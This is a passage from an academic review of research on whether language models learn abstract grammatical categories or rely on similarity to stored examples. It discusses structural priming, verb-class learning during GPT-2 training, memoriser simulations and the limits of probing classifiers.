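- **Phrases such as "a few days".** Without these, the models gave lower scores to the missing construction.
- **Measurements treated as singular, as in "6 months is a long time".** Removing these lowered the scores substantially too.
- **The tendency of "a" to precede adjectives more often than numbers.** Evening this out had a large effect, but it also affected n-gram models, so simple word statistics may be enough to explain it.
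- **Phrases such as "the usual forty dollars fine".** Removing these made almost no difference, although they look most like the missing construction.

Removing an equally large amount of unrelated text did less damage, so the drops were not just a result of losing data.

Controlling the training text strengthens a behavioural conclusion in two ways. Researchers know that the test phrase, or one very like it, almost certainly wasn't in the training text, whereas with an ordinary model a critic can always suggest that it was. They can also establish causes by changing one part of the training text and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. Misra and Mahowald have good evidence that the models learned the rare construction partly from more common ones. Whether they did so through an abstract rule about measurements or through resemblance between phrases is a separate question.

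An artificial language allows even tighter control. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures*, built one in which words of type M accompany the sequence BAA and words of type N accompany ABA. Both sequences contain two As and one B, so counts of which words occur together cannot separate M from N. A trained transformer's internal vectors still formed separate groups for the two types. When M and N both accompanied ABA, the groups never separated, even with fifteen times as much training. Counting pairs of words therefore can't explain the separation, though this evidence comes from vectors and not from outputs alone.

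### Structural priming

People tend to reuse sentence structures. After reading "A teacher cooked a worker a chicken", they are more likely to say "The guest threw the lady the pot" than after reading "A teacher cooked a chicken for a worker". Psychologists call this structural priming. The earlier sentence is the prime and the later one is the target.

Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, measured it in models by comparing the probability of one target after two primes:

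priming effect = log P(target | prime with the same structure) − log P(target | prime with the other structure)

Whether priming shows that a model represents abstract structure depends on the choice of sentences. The two primes describe the same event in nearly the same words, so they differ mainly in structure. In the strictest set of sentences, the primes share no nouns or verbs with the target and contain none that people associate with the target's nouns and verbs. In the dative sentences, the primes and target also use different articles and prepositions. If the target is still more probable after the prime that shares its structure, repeated words can't be the reason, and the model must have carried over something about the prime's structure.

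GPT-2 large, the model that Sinclair and colleagues studied most closely, showed this effect. The target was more probable after the matching prime in 65 per cent of cases for datives with a preposition ("threw the pot to the lady"), 72 per cent for datives with two objects ("threw the lady the pot"), 61 per cent for active sentences and 81 per cent for passives. The figure for passives is harder to interpret because every passive prime and target contained "by". Smaller versions of GPT-2 showed clear priming for only one of the two dative structures.

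A prime and a target that share no words can still be similar in meaning. "Bought an attorney a pie" and "sent the band the tea" both mention the recipient before the thing, so a model could carry over that order without using syntax. One of Sinclair and colleagues' own experiments supports this possibility. When they used absurd primes such as "The iron threw the hero to the chocolate", priming disappeared or reversed for active sentences and for datives with a preposition, and weakened for the other structures. People still show priming after such sentences.

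Other results count against the simplest explanations. The effect persisted when one of the sentences had a longer noun phrase, such as "a lady with a red bag", so the model was not just repeating a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The effect also grew when several primes in a row had the same structure, even though they shared no content words with the target.

Priming was much stronger when the sentences shared words. For some structures, repeating only articles, prepositions and auxiliaries gave the biggest boost, though such repetition seems to matter little in people. Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, found the same dependence in models with seven billion parameters, including Llama 2, with repeated words the strongest predictor of priming. When the sentences shared no words, only 26 to 38 per cent of items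 showed priming for both dative structures, and the models mostly favoured the two-object one.

Part of this imbalance comes from the measure. "The girl gave the ball to the boy" and "The girl gave the boy the ball" begin with the same four words. Any boost a prime gives to those words raises the score for one structure and lowers the score for the other by the same amount. When Jumelet and colleagues counted only the words after this point, the scores for the two structures were less opposed, but the tendency remained.

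Scoring a fixed sentence also doesn't show what a model will write. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, gave seven open-weight models a prime and the start of a new sentence, such as "The student sent the", and let them finish it. Even when a dative prime was otherwise unrelated to the new sentence, every model produced the prime's structure more often than after no prime, a non-dative prime or a dative prime of the other kind. The effect was generally stronger when the prime and the new sentence shared a noun, and completions that reused the structure also repeated more of the prime's words.

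The program that sorted the completions agreed with human labels 86 to 90 per cent of the time, but it was much less accurate on datives. For one model, half of the sentences the program labelled as datives with a preposition were something else. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but sorting errors are unlikely to explain the whole effect because the same pattern appeared in seven models.

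### What similarity alone could do

An exemplar learner would pass Berko's test. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, trained one on the same data as the language model GPT-J, along with a program that learns rules. All three had to turn invented adjectives into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness". In outline, an exemplar learner of this kind adds up the support for each ending from the words it has stored:

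support = sum of n × exp(−d)

Here d is how different a stored word is from the new one, and n is either 1 or the number of times the stored word occurred.

On regular patterns the two programs agreed, always choosing "-ity" for adjectives like "tegornable" and "-ness" for ones like "friquish", and GPT-J nearly always made the same choices. The two programs differed on adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous", where English varies between the two endings. For "pepulative", the rule learner chose "-ity", but GPT-J and the exemplar learner that counted occurrences chose "-ness", probably because "manipulativeness" is far more common than "manipulativity".

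That exemplar learner matched GPT-J on 69 per cent of the "-ive" words and 70 per cent of the "-ous" words, compared with at most 66 per cent for the rule learner. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J does not use rules here. That conclusion is too strong for such a small margin, since even the exemplar learner failed to match about 30 per cent of GPT-J's choices, and a different set of rules might do better. Their results do show that we cannot tell from regular answers to invented words whether a model is using rules or similarity.

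An exemplar learner could also produce most of the other results in this section. It could use "thax" correctly by treating it like "paint", and accept "a beautiful five days" because it had stored phrases like "a few days". Misra and Mahowald found that models generalised better when the examples they saw had more varied adjectives and nouns. An exemplar learner should too, because a new phrase is then more likely to resemble a stored one. The failure with "blorked" is roughly what one would expect from a learner that matches new sentences to old ones by word order. Such a learner would have found it much harder to succeed on the passives.

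A learner that gives extra weight to recent sentences can easily show priming when the prime and target share words. It could even reproduce the finding that less expected primes have stronger effects, which Jumelet and colleagues consider highly abstract. Suppose the learner has stored 10 sentences with a rare structure and 90 with a common one, and chooses between the structures in proportion to these counts. The probability of the rare structure is 11/101 after one more rare sentence and 10/101 after one more common sentence, so its priming effect is log(11/10), or about 0.095. The common structure's priming effect is log(91/90), or about 0.011.

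Priming without shared words is the hardest result to explain by sentence comparison alone. A learner that compares sentences only by their words would find nothing in common between "bought an attorney a pie" and "sent the band the tea". It could reproduce the effect if it treated "attorney" and "band" as similar because both appear in the recipient position, but grouping words by the positions they can fill already works much like a grammatical category.

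## Which is learned first, the category or the single word?

A trained model's correct answers on new words may come from a category or from similarity to stored examples. Jian and Manning tried to distinguish these explanations by tracking how the behaviour develops during training. Two accounts of how children learn verbs make opposite predictions about whether the category or the single word comes first. Language models are convenient for testing these accounts because researchers can save copies of a model throughout training and give every copy the same sentences.

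### Two accounts of early learning

On the abstraction-first account, children begin with general knowledge, such as how a noun's position in a sentence relates to its role in the event, and use it to learn particular verbs. Defenders point out that young children can use sentence structure alone to understand sentences with invented verbs. Children also extend structures to words that do not allow them, as in "you can't happy me".

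On the exemplar-first account, children begin by storing what they hear, and general patterns emerge gradually as they compare the stored examples. Its defenders point out that young children often use a verb only with the nouns and structures they have heard it with, and that they are slow to learn even something as basic as word order.

Suppose a learner is acquiring the verbs "give", "sell", "go" and "walk". If it learns categories first, it should soon expect a recipient after "gave it to the" and "sold it to the" and a place after "walked to the", while still treating "give" and "sell" alike. Only later should it learn that people sell things to customers more often than they give things to them. If it learns single words first, it should have separate expectations for "give" and "sell" before it treats them as similar. Neither order requires innate categories, and Jian and Manning stress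 that GPT-2 gets its categories from its training text.

### Following GPT-2 through training

The research centre Stanford CRFM (2021) trained five copies of GPT-2 small on a large collection of web text. Each copy started from different random values and trained for 400,000 steps, and the centre saved about 610 checkpoints (snapshots of the model) for each. Jian and Manning tested 450 checkpoints of one copy and confirmed the results in three. They took Wikipedia sentences containing verbs from four classes and cut each sentence off just before the noun of interest.

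| Class | Verbs | Sentences | Example | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *To*-dative | 35 | 1,841 | "Chipotle gave away free burritos to the" | A recipient |
| Motion | 36 | 1,942 | "Toby accordingly goes to the" | A destination |
| Reciprocal | 16 | 465 | "Cherry recalled Orr had refused to speak with the" | A partner |
| *Spray–load* | 16 | 404 | "Ray and Devon then sprayed the table with the" | A substance |

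The study compared dative verbs with motion verbs, and reciprocal verbs with *spray–load* verbs, so that both classes in each comparison used the same preposition. At each checkpoint, it averaged the next-token distributions over all of a verb's sentences to get one distribution per verb.

To compare two verbs, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is based on entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

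H(P) = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_V log p_V)

D(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

The average of two different distributions is more spread out than the two are on average, so the divergence is above zero unless P and Q are identical. It reaches its maximum, log 2 or about 0.693, when no word is possible in both. Suppose a model chooses only between "teacher" and "station". If it gives "teacher" a probability of 0.8 after one verb and 0.2 after another, the divergence is 0.19. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the divergence is only 0.005.

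Jian and Manning derived two measures from these divergences:

- **Item learning.** They averaged the divergences between verbs of the same class. When this average starts to rise, the model has begun to treat individual verbs differently.
- **Class learning.** For each verb, they compared its divergences from verbs in the other class with those from verbs in its own class. They used the Mann–Whitney U test, which puts all the divergences in order of size and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. They then recorded the share of verbs for which the other class was significantly further away, with p below 0.001.

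Dative verbs separated from motion verbs 50 training steps before verbs within a class began to diverge from each other. For reciprocal and *spray–load* verbs, both kinds of divergence began at the same step. The divergence between classes peaked at step 3,000 for dative and motion verbs and at step 1,000 for reciprocal and *spray–load* verbs, but verbs within each class continued to diverge until the end of training. Jian and Manning conclude that GPT-2 learns abstractions first.

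The classes separated 50 steps earlier, which is the smallest lead these data could show, because the checkpoints in this part of training are 50 steps apart. The onsets that coincided may also have differed by a few dozen steps in either direction. The three runs agree, so the lead is less likely to be an accident, but the evidence for it comes from only one of the two comparisons.

The words after the verb in these sentences also give a clue to its class. A dative verb usually has an object before "to", as in "gave away free burritos to the", whereas a motion verb often comes right before "to". *Spray–load* and reciprocal verbs differ in much the same way before "with". A model that used only the last few words could therefore partly separate the classes without having learned anything about the verbs. A fairer test would put all the verbs in the same frame, such as "They ... to the", although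 this would sound odd with many dative verbs.

### Nouns and word counts

Jian and Manning also followed four nouns through training. The finished model often predicted "public" and "family" after dative verbs, and "airport" and "scene" after motion verbs. They tracked how the probability of each noun after each verb changed during training, then used Spearman correlations, which compare only the order of the values, to measure how similar these trajectories were.

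The trajectories of "public" and "family" remained highly correlated for longer among dative verbs than among motion verbs, while those of "airport" and "scene" remained so for longer among motion verbs. Correlations between verbs of different classes were the lowest. They also rose little during training, whereas they might have risen more if GPT-2 had learned about each verb separately and then discovered what the verbs had in common.

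Any learner might show this pattern on the same text. To check, Jian and Manning built a baseline that only counts words. For each verb, it counted the words in a window of ten tokens, leaving out very common words such as "the". They gave it increasing amounts of text to imitate training. They also added 0.5 to every count, a standard correction called smoothing, so that words that had not yet appeared would not have a probability of zero.

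The baseline behaved differently from GPT-2. Its dative verbs first diverged from one another, then became more alike as the amount of text grew. Verbs of different classes were further apart than verbs of the same class only at that later stage. Jian and Manning take this as confirmation that an exemplar-first learner would not have produced GPT-2's results.

### Syntax in sequence or in parallel

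A second set of experiments tested whether GPT-2 learns syntax in the same order. For transitivity, Jian and Manning used 1,000 minimal pairs from BLiMP. "The truck hadn't astounded" needs an object, while "The truck hadn't fallen" does not. The words around the two verbs are the same, so the model cannot use them to infer each verb's class.

For relative clauses, they compared sentence beginnings such as "The person that they sold the land to" and "The person thinks that they sold the land to". In the first, "the person" is already the recipient, so no noun phrase should follow "to", while the second still needs a recipient.

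In all these tests, the class difference appeared as soon as the model's predictions for individual pairs began to change. Some relative-clause sentences seemed to separate at the start of training, but this was mostly because only one type contained "thinks". The effect shrank when Jian and Manning varied the verb.

GPT-2 learned relative clauses earlier for some verb classes than for others. The median onset was step 950 for reciprocal verbs and step 1,900 for dative verbs. If GPT-2 formed an abstraction here, it was at first narrower than linguists' general notion of a relative clause. Across the three runs, transitivity emerged before step 100, the verb classes after step 100 and relative clauses after step 1,000. Jian and Manning see this sequence as further support for abstraction-first learning, though they acknowledge that the order may simply reflect how common each construction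 is.

Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) found no such sequence in an earlier study, *Language acquisition*. They trained 48 GPT-2 models from different random starting values and gave them 96 tests, mostly of grammar, every 100 steps. They counted a skill as acquired when a model reached 90 per cent of its final accuracy on it. The models acquired the skills in similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.743 between models. But they learned the skills in parallel, and accuracy improved on 95 per cent of the tests within the first 300 steps, including those that the models took longest to master.

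The two findings may be compatible because they rest on different measures. Evanson and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement in simple sentences, questions and relative clauses, and took accuracy as a sign that a model had learned the structure. In relative clauses, accuracy never rose above chance when the subject and a nearby noun differed in number, so their models were apparently just matching the verb to the nearby noun. Jian and Manning measured whether the model predicted a noun phrase where one was missing, which is a more direct test of the structure.

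This also weakens Evanson and colleagues' comparison with children. In 46 of the 48 models, the order of learning was simple sentences, then questions, then relative clauses, the same as in 54 Hebrew-speaking children. But the children were producing relative clauses, while the models had learned only a shortcut for verb agreement inside them.

### Memorisers that learn classes first

*Exemplars in Disguise*, by Zachary Houghton and Vsevolod Kapatsinski, challenges the inference from the order of learning to the mechanism behind it. They simulated two learners with no categories. Each learner estimates the distribution for a verb only from that verb's data, so nothing it learns about "give" affects its predictions for "sell". Houghton and Kapatsinski call such learners "pure memorizers".

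The simulations use an invented language with two classes of 35 and 36 verbs and a vocabulary of 1,000 words. The learners do not store these classes. Each verb has 50 words that are especially likely to follow it. In one setting, all the verbs share 10 of these words, verbs in the same class share another 25, and the remaining 15 are specific to each verb.

Jian and Manning had judged the onsets of verb learning by eye from graphs, so Houghton and Kapatsinski needed exact rules. They dated class learning from the point where at least 10 per cent of verbs passed the Mann–Whitney test, and item learning from the point where the average divergence within classes rose above 0.01 and stayed there for three measurements. They took the 0.01 threshold from Jian and Manning's analysis of relative clauses.

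Their "Zero-Sensitivity Learner" moves smoothly from ignorance to full knowledge:

estimate = (1 − α) × uniform distribution + α × verb's true distribution

α starts at 0, when every word is equally likely, and ends at 1. Houghton and Kapatsinski ran the simulation 5,400 times, 50 for each of 108 versions of the language. Classes came first in 85 per cent of the runs and single verbs in 12 per cent. In the other 3 per cent, neither onset occurred. The exceptions came mostly from languages in which the two classes differed little and a verb's preferred words varied greatly in probability.

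This learner is rather artificial, because the simulation gives it the true distribution and it never stores an example. The "Variable-Sensitivity Learner" does learn from examples. It receives one word at a time for each verb and calculates

estimate for a word = (count + k) / (n + kV)

where the count is how often the word has followed the verb, n is the number of words the learner has met after that verb, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The constant k is the same kind of smoothing that Jian and Manning used in their baseline. It acts as if the learner had already met every word k times, so a large k makes the learner slow to change its predictions. The table shows the results of 5,400 runs for each value of k.

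| k | Classes first | Single verbs first | Same time | No onset detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 98% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% | 17% | 2% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% | 10% | 3% |

Changing one number turns a learner that looks exemplar-first into one that usually looks abstraction-first, though both versions store only how often each word has followed each verb.

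### Why the classes separate first

The reason is mainly how the two kinds of learning are measured. Class learning is measured by comparing ranks, and differences of any size can be ranked. Item learning requires the divergence to reach a fixed size. All divergences are tiny near the start of training, so class learning can be detected earlier.

The smooth learner makes this easy to work out. Call the true distributions of two verbs P and Q. The uniform part of the estimate is the same for both, so the difference between their estimates is

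α × (P − Q)

When two distributions are close together, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is approximately one eighth of the sum, over all words, of the squared difference in probability divided by the average probability. Near the uniform start, the average probability of each word is about 1/V. The divergence is therefore roughly

D ≈ α² × (V/8) × sum of (P − Q)²

The divergence grows as the square of learning progress. In the example with "teacher" and "station", moving from probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.6 and 0.4 doubles the difference between them and quadruples the divergence, from 0.005 to 0.020.

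The factor α² is the same for every pair of verbs, so early in learning it shrinks all the divergences without changing their order. If "give" ends up closer to "sell" than to "walk", it was usually closer from the first step.

In the language described above, each verb prefers 10 words shared by all verbs, 25 shared by its class and 15 of its own. Suppose each preferred word is 100 times as likely as any other word. When α is small, the divergence is then about 1.04α² between verbs in the same class and 2.77α² between verbs in different classes. At α = 0.001, these are about 0.000001 and 0.000003. Both are negligible, but every verb is further from all the verbs in the other class than from any in its own, so every verb passes the Mann–Whitney test. The divergence within classes does not reach 0.01 until α is about 0.135.

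At each point, the learner has acquired the same proportion of what verbs share with their class as of what is specific to each verb, so it does not learn the class first in any interesting sense. Lowering the threshold would not remove the problem, because a learner that improves smoothly crosses any threshold later than it passes a test without one.

The calculation also works if the starting distribution is not uniform, as long as it is the same for every verb. This matters because a transformer early in training may mostly predict common words, whatever the context.

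For the learner that counts words, two verbs of the same class may look different after a few examples because different words happened to come up. A large k shrinks these accidental differences, but it shrinks the systematic ones by about the same factor, so it barely changes the ranks and mainly delays the crossing of the threshold. For example, if two verbs have each appeared with a series of words, with none repeated or shared, their divergence passes 0.01 after 3 words when k is 0.1, after 20 when k is 0.5, and after 63 when k is 1. This delay gives the Mann–Whitney test more data with which to detect the classes before the threshold is crossed.

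The same reasoning weakens some of Jian and Manning's other evidence. In the smooth learner, each noun's probability after a verb rises or falls steadily. Any two steadily rising trajectories have a Spearman correlation of 1, so the trajectories of "public" after all the dative verbs could be highly correlated even if the learner treated each verb separately. The apparently sudden onsets are also less striking, because even steady learning would produce a long period near zero followed by a rapid rise in this measure. When a learner has made 1 per cent of its progress, the divergence is only a hundredth of what it will be at 10 per cent.

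However, the simulations do not cover relative clauses, where the same verb needs different predictions depending on earlier words. They also do not explain why transitivity emerged at least ten times sooner than relative clauses. A memoriser might learn common constructions sooner, but nobody has simulated this with the constructions that Jian and Manning used.

A better comparison would use ranks for both kinds of learning. Researchers could divide the sentences for "give" into two random halves and check whether the halves are closer to each other than to sentences with "sell". If they are, the model has learned something about "give" in particular. The smooth learner would pass this test as early as it passes the class test. If GPT-2 passed the class test clearly earlier, that would be better evidence that it learns the class before the single verb. Researchers would need the same frame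 for all verbs and enough sentences for each, and some verbs in Jian and Manning's data have fewer than ten.

### The smoothing in the original baseline

Houghton and Kapatsinski's explanation fits Jian and Manning's own count-based baseline less well. The baseline had a k of 0.5, a value at which the simulated learner was evenly split. But the strength of the smoothing also depends on the size of the vocabulary. In the simulation, a k of 0.5 amounts to 500 imaginary observations for each verb, and a k of 1 amounts to 1,000. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so if the baseline covered all of them, it started with about

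0.5 × 50,257 ≈ 25,000

imaginary observations for each verb. With that much smoothing, two verbs that had met entirely different words would need about 1,000 words each before their divergence passed 0.01. On Houghton and Kapatsinski's account this is a very insensitive learner, which should separate the classes first. Jian and Manning found the opposite.

Unequal word frequencies may be part of the explanation. In the main simulation every verb receives the same number of examples, but in real text "give" is far more common than "bequeath". Houghton and Kapatsinski also ran a version with unequal frequencies, in which the advantage shifted to classes only when k was between 3 and 5. That is still at most 5,000 imaginary observations, far fewer than 25,000.

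Frequency could also have affected the baseline in another way. Suppose two dative verbs have identical true distributions, but the baseline has processed 25,000 words with one and 250 with the other. Its estimate for the common verb will be halfway to the true distribution, while its estimate for the rare verb will have moved only 1 per cent of the way. The verbs will look different until the baseline has plenty of data for both. This would produce the rise and fall that Jian and Manning saw among dative verbs, so what looked like knowledge of individual verbs may partly have reflected how much text the baseline had processed for each.

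The baseline also counted words in a window of ten tokens, while GPT-2 predicted only the token after "the", so topic words may have hidden the classes in the baseline's counts. Jian and Manning report results for only one value of k on real text, and Houghton and Kapatsinski simulated only invented languages. Running the baseline on the original text with several values of k, and with equal numbers of examples for each verb, would show how much smoothing and frequency matter.

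The order of learning does not show that a model has categories, whatever explains the baseline. Jian and Manning needed to show that learners without categories do not separate classes first, and one counterexample refutes that. But the counterexample does not show that GPT-2 memorises either, and Houghton and Kapatsinski accept that transformers may turn out to be abstraction-first learners.

Jian and Manning have apparently not published a reply. Houghton and Kapatsinski write that they could not check their thresholds against GPT-2's learning curves because the checkpoints are not public. This seems to be a mistake. Stanford CRFM released only some of the checkpoints at first, but its *Download Models* page now links to all five copies of GPT-2 small and explains how to download individual checkpoints.

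### What a pure memoriser cannot do

Other experiments test something more useful than order: whether a model's experience with one context affects its predictions in another. A pure memoriser rules this out by design. Its smoothed estimate can be written as a weighted average:

estimate = w × observed frequency + (1 − w) × uniform distribution, where w = n / (n + kV)

When this learner has few examples of a verb, it relies on the assumption that all words are equally likely to follow. A learner that shares information between verbs would rely instead on what usually follows similar verbs.

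In *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, Kapatsinski (2026) found that GPT-2 does something like the latter. He trained it further on an artificial language of three-word strings. Each string began with one of 110 new words, continued with X or Y, and ended in A or B. The chance of A depended on both the first word and the middle word.

After one pass through the data, GPT-2 had learned the effect of X and Y but treated all first words alike. By the twentieth pass, it distinguished them. Its predictions stayed closer to the average for all strings with the same middle word when the first word was rare or when the strings in that group behaved alike. Hierarchical regression, a standard statistical method for combining individual and group data, gave similar results.

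Houghton and Kapatsinski cite this as a reason to expect transformers to behave like learners with a high k, because both give less weight to single observations. But the resemblance is limited, because GPT-2 moved its estimates towards the average of a group, which the pure memorisers in their simulations cannot do. They reply that sharing information need not involve a separate category and may just reflect how a network stores words. This raises the question of whether class knowledge and word knowledge can be separated.

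Kapatsinski's artificial language also makes grouping easy. Every string has a middle word, X or Y, that marks the group, so GPT-2 could begin by learning what usually follows X. English has no such word to mark "give" and "sell" as members of the same class.

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, trained 100 very small transformers on another artificial language, in which the learner has to discover the groups. Its strings had words from four categories in a fixed order, M, N, P and Q. The last three had subcategories that could combine only with their counterparts. For instance, of the 40 Q words, only the ten of type Q11 could follow one of the ten P11 words. The models first gave most of their probability to Q words in general, then to the correct half of them, and finally to the correct ten.

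This order is partly a matter of arithmetic. Every Q11 word is also a Q word, so the total probability of Q words can never be lower than that of Q11 words. The distribution of probability within Q is more informative. After 15,000 steps, one model ranked all 40 Q words above every other word as the next word after a P11 word, including the N and P words, which had never followed P11 words. But it also wrongly ranked some Q words that had never followed P11 words above some that had.

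A pure memoriser could not make this mistake because, whatever k is, it always gives a higher estimate to a word it has met after P11 than to one it has not. The model must therefore have used information from other strings. This is better evidence against pure memorisation than any difference in onset, though the networks had only one layer and four numbers per word, which may have forced them to learn broad distinctions first.

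Wang and colleagues show that their models generalised too broadly before they became more precise. A learner could do this with or without a stored category, so the result is not evidence against all exemplar learners. One that also used similar stored strings might make the same mistake if it had not yet learned that the P word matters more than the others for predicting what comes next.

Researchers could look for the same thing in GPT-2. "Bequeath" is a rare dative verb, so early checkpoints will have been trained on few examples of it, perhaps none. If these checkpoints already predicted a recipient after "bequeathed the house to the", and gave a recipient lower probability after a motion verb in a similar frame, they would have to be generalising from other verbs. Researchers would need to check that words such as "house" were not responsible, and to have a record of the text used in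 training up to that point.

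## Decoding a category from hidden states, and changing it

Even if an early copy of GPT-2 passed the test with "bequeath", researchers wouldn't know whether anything in the network marks the word as a dative verb. To find out, they have to decode the category from hidden states or change those states.

### Training a probing classifier

Suppose researchers want to know whether a network's hidden states distinguish nouns from verbs. They proceed as follows:

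1. They run the network on sentences in which people have labelled every word with its part of speech, and record each word's hidden state at one layer.
2. They feed these states to a classifier, usually a very simple one. A linear classifier multiplies the state h by a matrix A, adds a list of numbers b and applies softmax: p(label | h) = softmax(Ah + b).
3. They adjust A and b until the classifier gives the right labels high probabilities. The network itself stays fixed.
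4. They score the classifier on sentences that they kept out of its training.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained such classifiers on about 40,000 sentences, with each word assigned one of 45 part-of-speech labels. The hidden states came from ELMo, a network built from LSTMs. A linear classifier labelled 97.2 per cent of words correctly.

This accuracy shows that a simple calculation can recover the label from the hidden state, but not that ELMo sorts words by category. The state of "walk" may contain something that marks verbs in general, or it may only identify the word. In the second case, the classifier could have learned from the human labels that "walk" is usually a verb, and the knowledge about parts of speech would be in the classifier rather than in ELMo. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) illustrates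 this possibility with the same word.

Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks to measure how much a classifier can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "walk" might always be an adverb. These labels follow no rule of English, so a classifier can only learn them word by word. A classifier's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

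| Classifier | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The classifier with 1,000 units did barely better than the linear one on real parts of speech but far better on random ones, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear classifier was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may be ahead on accuracy only because it makes individual words easier to identify.

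Control tasks rely on the assumption that hidden states contain no information about the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption because of a result from its method, which uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48 per cent on random labels, although other tests suggested that it was highly selective. Each word has only one label, so a state that identifies the word contains most of what the control task requires. Accuracy on random labels therefore depends both on how much the classifier can memorise and on how clearly the states identify words.

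Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, also object that the control task is too unlike English. In English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best solution is a look-up table. They see no reason to prefer classifiers that are bad at memorising, since people memorise a great deal when they learn a language. This is a good argument against choosing a classifier for its selectivity alone. But to find out whether the network has a noun category, we still need to know whether the classifier memorised the labels itself.

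A more direct check is to keep every instance of some words out of the classifier's training and then score it on those words, whose labels it can't have memorised. Researchers can also score it only on words such as "walk" that occur as both nouns and verbs. Identifying such a word doesn't reveal its category, so the classifier must use something that the network took from the context.

### The sentence already contains the information

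Pimentel and colleagues have a more basic objection, which would apply even to a perfectly selective classifier. They measure what a hidden state R reveals about a part of speech T by their mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the part of speech before anyone looks at the state, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. BERT calculates its hidden states from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about T than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same states, which is almost certain when each state is a list of hundreds of precise numbers, someone could in principle work out the sentence from the states. In that case, the states contain exactly as much information about T as the sentence.

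By this measure, finding that BERT's states "contain" syntax is trivial, because the same would be true of a network with random weights, as long as it gave different sentences different states. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that there is no difference between a classifier learning the task and revealing what the network encodes, and that researchers should estimate the information with the most accurate classifier they can get.

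They also measured how much information BERT's states add to a fixed, context-independent vector for each word. In English, the initial uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. The fixed vectors reduced it to 0.39 bits and BERT's states to 0.23, a gain of only 4.4 per cent of the initial uncertainty. BERT's states did better than the fixed vectors in five of eleven languages. In Turkish they did worse by 4.2 per cent, which is impossible in theory and must reflect the limits of the training data. For grammatical relations such as subject and object, which depend more on context, BERT's advantage in English was 12.2 per cent. So most of the information that a classifier needs to label parts of speech comes from the words themselves, and a high overall score is poor evidence that a network recognises when "walk" is a noun.

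The theorem is correct, but the amount of information present matters little to how the network works, because later layers can use only information in a form they can process. An encrypted letter likewise contains the same information as the original, but nobody can read it without the key. Pimentel and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest that researchers try to define "ease of extraction", but they don't do so themselves.

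*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces a classifier's accuracy with the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. The count includes the bits needed to describe the classifier itself, so a classifier that stores a separate label for each of thousands of words has a long description even if it makes no mistakes. With this measure, researchers no longer have to tune a classifier until it is selective.

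Control tasks have nevertheless remained in use. A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still explains them and defines selectivity as Hewitt and Liang did. Another paper from that month, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adapts them to a different shortcut. Its classifiers predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover an answer when researchers transfer it. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a classifier could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 classifiers in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. Adapting the controls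 is sensible because random labels for each word are useful only when word identity is the likely shortcut.

### Information that a network does not use

Even if a property is easy to decode, the network may not use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed this by training networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One set of networks learned from about 70,000 pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Another set learned from the same number of ordinary pairs.

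A classifier then predicted tense from the networks' representations of new sentences. For one type of network, it was right 82.8 per cent of the time after past-tense training and 82.9 per cent after ordinary training, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The test sentences used different verbs from the classifier's training sentences, so it can't have relied on memorising which verbs were in the past tense.

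Most of the information about tense came from the word vectors, which an earlier program had trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the networks with random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63 per cent for both kinds of training. This was still above chance, so the networks carried some information about tense that their task did not require. In a simpler experiment, networks had to compare the first letters of two strings. The task did not depend on the letter "c", which appeared at a random later position in half the strings. A classifier could still detect the "c" well above chance, although less reliably when the networks had smaller hidden states.

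These networks are older and simpler than transformers. Language models also differ from them in that few grammatical properties are useless to a language model, since almost any of them helps to predict the next word in some sentence. But researchers usually want to explain a particular behaviour, such as choosing "is" over "are", and a model may encode a property without using it to produce that behaviour. Ravichander and colleagues also note that researchers can't tell from a classifier alone whether it has detected tense itself or something correlated with tense.

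### Good choices and a classifier that finds nothing

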